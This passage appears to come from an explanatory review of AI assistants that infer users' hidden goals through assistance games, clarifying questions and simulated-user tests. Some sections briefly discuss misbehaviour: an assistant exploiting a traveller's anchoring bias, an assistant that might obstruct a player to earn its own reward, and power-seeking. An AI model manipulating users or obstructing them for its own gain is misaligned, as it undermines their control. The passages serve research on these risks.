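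De Peuter and Kaski note that some biases may lead users to follow bad advice, but that the assistant can allow for this if its user model includes those biases. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) offers another remedy, which is to learn which advice people accept and choose when to offer any. The paper finds that advising on every decision is best if people reliably reject bad advice and considering it doesn't burden them, but that the selective approach does better when people are less discerning.

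### Suggestions too large to judge

People can also reject a good suggestion because it is hard to check. Moving one café is easy to evaluate, but a completely new afternoon takes some study, and a busy traveller might dismiss it without looking. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this to the user model with the formula

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d)))),

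where ΔV is how much the suggestion would improve the design in the user's eyes, d is how far it is from the current design, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate. The number ρ measures how strongly this difficulty puts off a particular user, and κ measures how decisively they respond.

In one example from Zhu and colleagues, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d², and the improvement equals the distance. The user accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time, and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time. The change of size 3 is close to the best one for learning ρ. The response to a tiny change reveals little about how the user tolerates large ones, and a rejection of an enormous change also reveals little because almost everyone would reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size is one that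 the user will probably reject.

An assistant that only tries to get its next suggestion accepted will therefore miss useful evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a task that allowed two suggestions. Their planner always began with a modest suggestion chosen to reveal the user's preference, and it reached the preferred result 81.5% of the time. Another planner planned equally far ahead but did not account for what the first response would reveal. It suggested a final result immediately and succeeded 55.5% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two goals.

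In a longer task where large changes were hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, against 21.5% for the best method that looked only one suggestion ahead. When large changes were easier to evaluate, it had no advantage. All the users were simulated, and the distance between two designs is only a crude measure of how hard a change is to evaluate. For example, swapping two museums changes the plan less than moving every stop by ten minutes, but may take more thought.

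Users also make puzzling choices because they forget things. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who acts sensibly on faulty memories, such as a traveller who has forgotten that the museum closes at noon. Their software used fewer than 100 actions in a maze to estimate how quickly simulated users forgot. An assistant could then learn when a reminder was enough and when the user needed to be told what to do. The traveller, for example, may find a reminder of the closing time more useful than a suggestion to visit another museum.

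### Goals and users outside the model

The assistant can only infer goals that its developers have allowed for. In the simulated day trips, every traveller liked spending more time at interesting sights and none valued rest, so the assistant could not infer that a traveller wanted an unhurried day. If such a traveller dropped a stop, the assistant would have to conclude that they disliked the stop's topics or price, and would probably suggest a different sight in its place.

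De Peuter and Kaski observed a mild form of this problem. Their software represented the possible goals with a limited sample that usually did not include the traveller's exact goal. Late in the planning, every method's estimate of the goal had little uncertainty left but was still considerably wrong. The adviser still worked because its simulated users kept rejecting bad suggestions.

The formal model also assumes the goal stays fixed while the user works, so a traveller who starts to enjoy museums halfway through planning would look inconsistent to this assistant.

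De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the user model has the wrong form, which they consider likely with real people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this matters, though in a different setting. It compared eight models of how people build houses in Minecraft. Models that assumed players were rational or nearly rational predicted real players' actions badly. A model close to the softmax rule scored 12.2 on a measure of prediction error, while one that imitated recorded players scored 1.9. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. De Peuter and Kaski's formula could accommodate such a combination, since a developer could estimate p(a), the user's initial leanings, from records of real choices.

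### Tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their assistant on 16 people, so their study is one of the closest to a human test of this approach. Each participant built a house from a plan that the assistant could not see. The assistant inferred the plan, one of more than 10^400 possibilities, from what the participant built. It had learned how to help through tree search. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed that it removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

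This is good evidence that software can infer a complicated hidden goal from a real person's behaviour quickly enough to help. But the participants had a finished plan in front of them, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The assistant also placed blocks itself instead of suggesting where they should go, so the study does not show whether people reject bad suggestions.

Helping people may not require inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase what the programmer can do next, without estimating what they intend. In its user study, 78% of participants preferred this assistant to a baseline, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. A travel planner might similarly handle the parts that suit almost any day, such as putting the chosen sights in a sensible order, and leave the decision about the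 museum to the traveller.

De Peuter and Kaski's experiments covered only suggestions of specific actions, though their framework allows for other kinds of advice. Users differ in the kind they prefer. In the interviews for *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), 11 participants preferred an assistant that recommended a decision, and 10 preferred one that built on their own reasoning. Some of the second group said it gave them more control, while others found its feedback too general to act on. An assistant might therefore have to learn which kind of help a user wants as well as what their goal is.

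### Using the model against the user

De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a highly accurate user model could find ways to weaken the user's control, such as exploiting biases. For example, a traveller with an anchoring bias won't consider a museum a kilometre from the route, but might accept a café halfway there. Once the café is in the plan, the museum is within 500 metres of the route and the traveller will consider it. The hybrid assistant benefited from a similar effect in the simulations. The sights it added at the start lengthened the route, so more places were within reach, and anchored travellers accepted more of its first suggestions.

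Suggesting the café is a considerate way to help the traveller past a bias if they would love the museum, but the same two suggestions are manipulation if the museum pays the developer for each visitor. AI-advised decision-making scores suggestions by the user's estimated goal, so its search does not aim to benefit the museum. But if that estimate is wrong, the search will look for ways around the traveller's resistance to a bad plan just as it would for a good one.

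## Deciding whether to ask, suggest or act

An assistant that is unsure of the goal can ask about it before suggesting anything. Asking takes the user's time, so the assistant needs a way to judge whether the answer is worth that time.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant can ask whether the traveller wants to see a lot or have an unhurried day, and the two are equally likely. Without an answer, its best suggestion is the park, with an expected utility of 1.5. With a truthful answer, it can suggest the museum to a traveller who wants to see a lot (+4) or dropping a stop to one who wants an unhurried day (+3), for an average of 3.5. The answer therefore adds 2 to the expected utility, and the assistant should ask if the question itself lowers the traveller's utility by less than that.

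For any probability q that the traveller wants an unhurried day, a truthful answer leads to an expected utility of 4 × (1 − q) + 3 × q = 4 − q. The value of the question is the difference between this and the best suggestion without an answer:

V(q) = (4 − q) − max(4 − 7q, 2 − q, 5q − 2).

This equals 6q when q is below one third, 2 when it is between one third and two thirds, and 6(1 − q) above that. The table applies the formula to the goal models from the Sunday draft. The last column repeats the calculation for travellers who give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

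| Probability of wanting an unhurried day | Best suggestion without asking | With a truthful answer | Value of the question | Value if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Park, 1.50 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.66 | Park, 1.34 | 3.34 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | Drop a stop, 2.75 | 3.05 | 0.30 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is exact, because the assistant would suggest dropping a stop after either answer and so has no reason to ask. Suppose it is 95% sure that the traveller wants an unhurried day, and the traveller answers wrongly 10% of the time. If the traveller says "I want to see a lot", that probability falls only to 0.68, and dropping a stop is still the best suggestion.

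The answer is worth more if the assistant can reuse it, which favours asking early. At 0.95, a truthful answer gains 0.30 on one day but 2.1 over a seven-day holiday, provided the traveller wants the same kind of day throughout.

Asking about the goal is worth less if the traveller can recognise bad suggestions. In the earlier model of a traveller who chooses first and then considers advice, suggesting the museum at even odds gave an average utility of 3.03. Knowing the goal would raise this to 3.50, so the answer is worth about 0.5 instead of 2. The traveller's response to the museum also gives the assistant evidence about the goal, so making a suggestion that is easy to judge may take less effort than asking.

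### A game with one shared goal

This calculation covers a single question, whereas an assistance game models the whole interaction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by the possible states of the world, the actions open to a person (the user) and a robot (the assistant), and a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and a hidden parameter θ. Both players receive the same reward after every step, but only the person knows θ at the start. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ.

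The robot has a reason to ask and the person has a reason to explain, because the robot can get more reward for both of them once it knows what the person wants. The rules don't directly reward asking or explaining.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this cooperation because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wants the robot's help in future would slow down and demonstrate both.

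In their numerical example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth very slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, about 4 more than before, although the person's own work is worth 0.02 less.

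Making one of each is the best choice when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92 × (1 − θ), which is true for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

This is the same kind of planning as the traveller's "like" for a dull church, and it helps here even though the robot assumes nobody plans this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if they perform the task itself less well. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, a robot learning to move around a grid did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that only maximised the immediate reward.

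They also prove that, in the best pair of strategies, the robot only needs to keep track of the current state and its probabilities for each θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, but the proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which a traveller and a newly installed app have not done.

### Learning and helping at the same time

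Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), gave another reason not to finish learning the goal before optimising for it. In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions. The robot doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling when she gets home. A robot that had to finish learning before it started baking couldn't make the crust until then.

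The robot does not ask the user about everything. How she likes to dispose of spoiled food matters only if the ingredients have gone bad. If she is going to help with the baking, the robot can watch which fruit she picks up instead of asking.

A single policy that combines learning the user's goals with helping can always ask all its questions first, as a two-stage system does. The best combined policy therefore performs at least as well as the best two-stage one. It performs better when there is useful work to do before the user answers, or when doing the work shows which questions matter. But the best combined policy is harder to compute, so an approximate version could perform worse than a good two-stage system.

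For the day trip, the assistant can start by putting the stops in a sensible order. It can wait to ask about the museum until the traveller starts looking at the afternoon.

Sometimes waiting is best. Suppose the traveller is asleep and the assistant can make only one, irreversible change to the plan. Adding the park now is worth 1.5, while waiting for a truthful answer in the morning is worth 3.5 if the museum still has tickets. Even if the museum is certain to sell out overnight, waiting is worth 2.5, because a traveller who wants to see a lot can still add the park (+2) and the other kind of traveller can still drop a stop (+3). If the assistant could hold a refundable museum ticket, at a loss of 0.2 to the traveller, waiting would be worth 3.3.

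*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a game in which the assistant learns the true goal only after a delay. Until then, the best policy balances the reward the assistant expects now against its ability to pursue a range of goals later. This gives the assistant a reason to be cautious without a separate rule against irreversible actions, although it will still take one if it is confident enough about the goal.

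### A building assistant that acts or waits

Laidlaw and colleagues built the Minecraft assistant described earlier by solving an assistance game on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Each correct change to the house gives both players 1 point, and each wrong change takes 1 away from both. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so it must decide at each step whether it has enough information about the house to act.

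Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a neural network with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning), but the resulting assistant didn't help. A simulated player needed about 200 actions alone and 203 with the assistant. The researchers think the reward was too noisy. Most of the blocks that the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn was to build almost nothing.

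The AssistanceZero algorithm, tested with an assistant that helps a player build a house from blocks, separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the player will do next. A tree search then uses both predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With this assistant, the simulated player needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. The best of several modified PPO assistants built 7%.

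One of those modifications rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This made the signal clearer, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing from doing this.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on ordinary AI products. One predicted the player's next actions and carried them out when its confidence was high, much as a code-completion tool does. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The ratings in the human study also favoured AssistanceZero.

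Part of the advantage probably comes from tasks like the pie crust, which an assistant can start early. It can dig out a foundation while knowing little about the finished house, but it needs specific information to decorate.

### Guarantees for repeated assistance

People use an assistant many times, and what they want can differ each time. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, model this as a game of T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. For example, a traveller in the mood for a quiet morning might open the list of parks, and the assistant has to learn what the traveller usually wants when they open that list.

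They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most reward in hindsight. The number α sets how demanding the comparison is. With α = 1, the players' reward is compared with the best pair's full reward, and with α = 0.5 it is compared with half of it.

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard because there are so many pairs. Suppose a traveller has ten possible moods and five actions for expressing them, and the assistant has 20 possible responses. The traveller's strategy assigns an action to every mood, and the assistant's assigns a response to every action, so there are 5¹⁰ × 20⁵ pairs, or about 3 × 10¹³.

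Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so halving the limit on average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how sequences of the person's actions correspond to strategies for the assistant, total regret grows no faster than roughly √T, and halving the limit on the average takes only about four times as many rounds.

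The hardness result is that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, efficient algorithms that use random choices could solve problems that computer scientists believe they cannot. This limit applies to the worst case. A game as small as the day trip, with two goals and four options, is easy to solve exactly, and many larger games may be easier than the worst ones.

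A bigger problem for real assistants is that the theorem also prescribes the person's behaviour. The person's algorithm works out a good joint strategy from all past preferences and follows the person's part of it. It rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt after each change. Travellers won't run an algorithm, but this division of labour makes sense for people too, because an assistant learns faster from someone whose signals keep the same meaning.

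The preferences may change from round to round, but the guarantees hold only if the preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. The guarantees therefore don't cover a traveller who comes to like museums because the assistant keeps suggesting them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on learning when preferences do depend on earlier rounds.

### Where assistance games fall short

As in De Peuter and Kaski's framework, the developer has to supply the possible goals and the user model. Whether the assistant asks depends on both, so the game makes it cautious only about uncertainty that its model includes. Suppose the traveller's main concern is a toddler who needs a nap at two, but the assistant considers only the two usual goals. After a few dropped stops, it might be 99% sure that the traveller wants an unhurried day. By the formula above, a truthful answer is then worth only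 0.06, so the assistant stops asking, although it has never considered the right goal.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which of several options they like. Assistance helped most of the simulated learners, but the results could be worse than with no assistance when the assistant wrongly assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made random slips. An assistant could make a similar mistake by treating a tourist's first museum visit as evidence that they like museums, when they may still be finding out.

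Another objection is that the theory may not fit assistants that are large neural networks. The theory describes an assistant that tracks what the user might want and narrows this down from the user's behaviour, but training doesn't directly install that reasoning. It selects a network that behaves well on the training examples, and many different networks would. Some might represent uncertainty about the user, while others might have learned habits that only look the same on those examples, such as asking one question before every plan. These networks could behave differently when a request is unfamiliar.

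AssistanceZero partly meets this objection because part of its network explicitly predicts the goal. However, the assistant performed just as well when it chose actions directly from another part of the network, without using those predictions to plan, so its good behaviour doesn't show how it reaches its decisions.

The objection is weaker if assistance games only describe how an assistant should behave in use, and developers treat the choice of training method as a separate problem. Laidlaw and colleagues go further and suggest training language models on a chat version of the game, in which a simulated user has a hidden task and a separate model judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. This would give the assistant an incentive to ask questions when the task is unclear, over several turns if necessary. Current methods usually discourage this because they reward single replies.

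### Helping without inferring a goal

If a person's goals are hard to infer, an assistant could try to help with whatever they might want by increasing their empowerment, which measures how much their actions influence what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Suppose a traveller has booked a museum tour that leaves two possible plans for the afternoon, and moving the tour to the morning would leave eight. With base-2 logarithms, the move raises empowerment from 1 to 3, and the assistant doesn't need to know which plan the traveller will choose.

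*AvE* (2020) adds this quantity to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment),

where c sets how much empowerment counts. It makes no assumption that the person is rational or able to reach their goal alone.

Empowerment is hard to calculate in large problems because there are too many outcomes to count. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains a neural network to estimate a similar quantity. Its method did better than earlier ones on artificial tests and worked in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the coding study mentioned earlier, later applied the idea to language models.

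Maximising a user's empowerment, meaning the number of options left open to them, avoids a confident wrong guess about their goal, but it also counts options they don't want. Six shopping streets within reach add more to the count than one park, even for a traveller who hates shopping. A traveller who wants an unhurried day may also be happier with fewer decisions. And empowerment gives no basis for deciding whether to add a museum if the plans with and without it leave equally many options open.

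In an assistance game, the assistant also values keeping options open, but it weights each option by how likely the user is to want it. This works better than empowerment if the weights are roughly right, but worse if they are badly wrong. Empowerment therefore seems most useful early on, when the assistant has little evidence of what the user wants.

### What language models ask

Most people now encounter this choice between asking and acting when they talk to a language model. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can discover preferences that a user mentions only when asked. Another language model played the user in three tasks: playing 20 Questions, answering a question to suit the user, and summarising a text to suit the user. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number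 of hidden preferences.

In one conversation, a visitor to Mumbai asks for restaurants but doesn't mention that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then price and style, and found the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked about Indian regions, then dishes from one region, then festivals, and reached dietary restrictions only on its fifth question. Qwen's questions each followed naturally from the previous answer, but they narrowed too soon.

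The four models tested are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. The models also didn't have to decide when they had asked enough, as a real assistant does. After each answer, the model wrote a full reply, and the conversation ended as soon as a judge found that the reply satisfied every preference.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision directly. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, contains 100 optimisation problems, each with about half of its rules removed from the description, such as the rule on whether a courier must return to the starting point. The AI model questions a simulated user, who answers only what it asks, and then declares that it is ready to build the mathematical model.

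Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the four models, which also included GPT-5.5, but it recovered every important missing rule in only 58% of attempts, whether it asked open questions or offered a choice of answers. When asking open questions, it asked an average of about 3.5 and made 0.42 silent assumptions per attempt. A silent assumption means treating a missing rule as settled without checking, such as planning every route as a round trip.

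Ge and colleagues then built InterOPT, which separates looking for gaps from choosing questions. At each turn, a language model adds up to three unresolved points to a running list, then decides whether to continue. If it continues, it drafts three questions about points on the list and picks one. They tested the method with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Method | Questions asked | Recovered every important rule | Silent assumptions per attempt |
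|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, plain model | 3.2 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Open questions, InterOPT | 4.8 | 54% | 0.56 |
| Open questions, ORPilot's interview method | 4.9 | 58% | 0.27 |
| Choice of answers, plain model | 2.4 | 51% | 0.69 |
| Choice of answers, InterOPT | 10.0 | 68% | 0.37 |

InterOPT helped most when users picked from a list of answers, but in that setting it asked about four times as many questions as the plain model. With open questions, an earlier system, ORPilot, did better than InterOPT for about the same effort. InterOPT's main failing with open questions was stopping too soon, which happened in 41% of attempts. Its list of points to settle didn't prevent this, because the model could declare itself ready while some were still open.

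An assistant that offers a choice of answers also needs to let the user correct them. When the user had to choose the closest of three answers, even if none was right, the plain model recovered every important rule in 45% of attempts. Adding a fourth option, which let the user write a correction in their own words, raised this to 51%.

*ParetoChat* distinguishes clarifying the problem from finding the user's trade-offs within it. OR-Clarify tests clarification. It would count "Must the day end at the hotel?" as a good question, but it has no hidden preferences for the assistant to discover. It also gives credit for asking about any missing rule that changes the mathematical model, even if the rule would not change the best plan.

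### Questions that change the plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure what each missing fact is worth. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as arranging shared rides or staff shifts. A person, or a language model standing in for one, holds facts that are missing from the assistant's records. For each fact, a solver computes

Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

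A loss of 0 means the plan is optimal, and a loss of 1 means that nobody could carry it out or that its cost makes it at least as bad. Δ is therefore the loss that the safest plan still risks if the assistant doesn't ask. It is based on the worse of the two cases, whereas the day-trip calculation averaged over them. Both methods give the user's answer a value of zero when the same plan is best in both cases.

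A fact can matter a great deal to the user and still have a Δ of zero. In a sweet-blending task, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so the assistant loses nothing by not asking about it. A change in the price of maltose, however, does change the best blend.

The value of a missing fact also depends on what the assistant already knows. In a task with two vehicles, the first must return by 11:40 in the records, but today it must return by 10:00. This fact has a Δ of 0.353 on its own and 0.007 once the assistant knows all the other missing facts. For a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes, Δ rises from 0 to 0.141, so no fixed list of important questions would be right for both situations.

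Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with similar facts that don't affect the plan. For example, the first vehicle's return time affects the plan and the second's doesn't, though they sound equally important. A model that works out what its plan depends on should ask about the first vehicle more often. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones, so they did only slightly better than a model that asked without regard to the plan.

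| Model | Questions per task | First plan, after asking: average loss | Plan when told every fact: average loss | Final plan, after up to two revisions: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The models could usually make a good plan when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from failing to get them. Asking more questions was not enough to fix this, as GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions on the larger tasks and still learned only 37% of the useful facts.

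Users in the test answered only questions about a specific object, so the assistant learned nothing by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" A real traveller might well reply, "Yes, we have a toddler with us." Three of the four models were Flash versions, which developers typically build for speed and low cost. Only 9% of the hidden facts changed what the plan should aim for, while the rest changed numbers, rules or what was available, so the study is better evidence about missing circumstances than about unstated tastes, which are probably harder to ask about.

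An assistant could try to imitate the solver's calculation. Before asking whether the museum closes early, it would plan the day both ways and skip the question if the two plans matched. It would still have to think of the question, which the solver in the benchmark never had to do. The approach also may not help, since using a solver to pick the most important questions didn't clearly help in SAILOR, described earlier.

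The last column of the table supports suggesting a plan and seeing how the user responds. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after users rejected its plans. Suggesting first is reasonable when users can spot a wrong plan at a glance, as with a museum on a map, but it is a bad way to find out a driver's return time if the first plan goes straight to the drivers.

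Rejections can also be uninformative. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the user, and 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A traveller who says "No, not that" may dislike museums, or may like this one but need to be back by two. The assistant can then ask when the day has to end, a question that is easier to think of once a plan has been rejected.

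## Testing an assistant against the user's goal

Nobody can look up how much a result is worth to the user, so developers can't tell whether an assistant is working just by checking which suggestions the user accepts or rejects. They can instead simulate users whose goals they have written themselves, or compare what happens to real people with and without the assistant.

### Why acceptance rate misleads

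The less valuable suggestion can have the higher acceptance rate, as the park did compared with dropping a stop. Even suggestions that aren't worth reading can have the higher rate. Suppose travellers accept 80% of a cautious assistant's small changes, with an average gain of 0.2 per accepted change, and 40% of a bold assistant's bigger ones, with an average gain of 1.5. The cautious assistant gains 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per suggestion and the bold one gains 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60.

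If we subtract 0.2 for the attention each suggestion takes, the cautious assistant leaves the traveller worse off by 0.04 per suggestion, even though travellers accept four out of five. Big changes probably take longer to judge, but the bold assistant stays ahead unless the deduction for each of its suggestions is at least 0.44 larger.

Tests of coding assistants show a similar mismatch. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time on tasks with the larger of two CodeLlama models, yet they accepted 5% of its suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's. The difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance, but the rates did not reflect the time saved with the larger model. The programmers' comments pointed to other possible reasons for the low rate, such as suggestions that seemed to ignore the surrounding code.

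The acceptance rate is still somewhat informative. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, reports a clear link between measures of usage and programmers' productivity or happiness, but warns that acceptance may be an incomplete measure. Such links can be partly circular. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), people who accepted more lines of code at once also reported higher productivity, but one item in the productivity questionnaire was about producing more lines of code. The survey also did not measure how much of the accepted code they later rewrote.

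A developer can measure the gain from suggestions directly by withholding some of them at random. Some travellers see the museum suggestion, others see nothing at the same point, and both groups later rate the planning and the day. The difference between their average ratings accounts for the attention a suggestion takes and the changes travellers would have made anyway.

### Simulated users with a hidden goal

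Ratings from real travellers are slow to collect and noisy. In a simulation, the developer writes a utility function for an artificial user, hides it from the assistant and lets the two work together. The developer can then calculate the regret exactly:

regret = utility of the best possible result − utility of the result reached.

Regret alone doesn't show how much the assistant contributed, because on an easy problem it will be low without any help. The developer therefore also needs to run the same simulated user alone, and an optimiser that has the true goal. Together they give the share of the possible improvement that the assistant achieved:

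share = (assisted − alone) / (optimiser with the true goal − alone).

The earlier simulated traveller, who wants an unhurried day and picks a change before considering advice, gets an average utility of 2.05 without an assistant. The best change is worth 3. An assistant that suggests the park raises the average to 2.22, which is less than a fifth of the possible improvement. In De Peuter and Kaski's simulated stockroom, advice achieved about 97% of the possible improvement there.

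The optimiser given the true goal also helps to locate faults. If both it and the assistant score badly, the search is weak, and asking the user better questions won't help. If it scores well and the assistant doesn't, the assistant has probably inferred the wrong goal.

### Simulated parents and principals

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, used hidden utility functions to test assistants that talk with their users. The task was to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. GPT-4.1 played parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each simulated user's utility depended on when one particular school started, whether too many students started at the same time (which raises bus costs), and how far start times moved on average. The researchers wrote 109 utility functions and varied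 how precisely the users talked and how much feedback the users got on each schedule, which made 436 simulated users.

One of them was a parent who wanted a preschool to start as early as possible. A 7:50 start was worth 0.252, keeping the average change below 11.5 minutes was worth 0.416, and keeping the busiest start time below 2,500 students was worth 0.332. No schedule achieved all three. The best schedule for this parent achieved the last two, for a total of 0.748, and started the preschool at 9:30, the latest time available.

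The table shows the best-performing assistant's score, which is the utility of the schedule divided by the highest utility the user could get.

| Setting | Average score | Found a best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One request, one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| The same, with the user told to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

The study did not test users working alone, but the starting schedule can serve as a baseline. Measured from that baseline, a single exchange achieved about a third of the possible improvement and a conversation achieved 84%. The success rate in full conversations ranged from 44% for vague users who learned only whether a schedule was the best possible to 76% for precise users who also learned what was missing.

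This assistant could change the problem only through four fixed tools, such as one that sets or forbids a school's start time. A general-purpose chatbot with no description of the problem found a best schedule in 31.4% of conversations, and often tested schedules one by one instead of optimising. With GPT-5, the chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7%, compared with 63.3% with the tools, and later models may have narrowed the gap further. Another assistant, which wrote its own code, offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant removed the requirement for one school to have a start time, so a user's approval doesn't show that the mathematical model is right.

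The simulated users in Drossman and colleagues' study had complete utility tables from the start. They could discover which combinations were feasible, while the assistant discovered which wishes mattered most. The results are therefore better evidence about communicating a goal than about forming one, although Drossman and colleagues argue that conversation did better because it let users discover their preferences. The simulated user in *ParetoChat* comes closer to forming a goal, because it learned a plan's score only after receiving the plan.

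The simulated users also had advantages that real ones lack. A tool showed them when they had reached the highest possible utility, and they were instructed to continue until then, though about a third stopped early. The researchers scored each conversation by the best schedule that came up in it, whereas a real parent might settle on a worse one.

### When the simulated user fits the assistant too well

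In the school study, the users cared only about things the optimiser could already measure. No parent had a need it couldn't measure, such as two schools starting at different times so that they could drop off a child at each.

A test is even easier to pass if the simulator and the assistant use the same user model. Suppose a developer simulates travellers with the softmax rule at β = 0.5 and gives the assistant the same rule. When a traveller drops a stop, the assistant assigns a 95% probability to their wanting an unhurried day, and it is right 95% of the time because the simulated travellers make errors at the rate its model predicts. Passing this test shows that the assistant calculates correctly, but not that real travellers follow the rule.

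If half of the simulated travellers who want to see a lot misjudge the length of the day, as in the earlier example, the assistant's confidence after a dropped stop is still 95%, but its inference is right only 66% of the time. If it suggests dropping a stop from the next draft too, the predicted average gain is 2.75 but the actual average is 1.29.

Developers should therefore test an assistant on several kinds of simulated user, including some that break its assumptions, and report the worst results as well as the average. Records of real behaviour, where they exist, are a better basis for a simulator. Language models are convenient, but Gröner and Chiou's comparison of GPT-4o with human editors suggests they can be much easier to learn from than people.

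### Two travellers who begin alike

A good average score can hide a particular fault, so it helps to build test cases that would expose it. For example, two simulated travellers, one who wants to see a lot and one who wants an unhurried day, can both start with "Help me plan a nice day" and then add a park to Saturday's plan.

A good assistant treats the two travellers the same at first, because it has no evidence that they differ. When it starts on Sunday's draft, it puts the probability of an unhurried day at 0.49. It should then ask about the goal or suggest something they would respond to differently, such as the museum. Once their responses differ, one should get suggestions for seeing more and the other for slowing down.

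The developer counts the rounds until each traveller gets the right suggestion. If both travellers keep getting the same suggestions, the assistant probably has a built-in objective or no way to represent pace. If the suggestions differ before the travellers have behaved differently, the difference comes from chance or from something irrelevant, such as a name. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the developer should repeat the test many times.

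### A goal that changes midway

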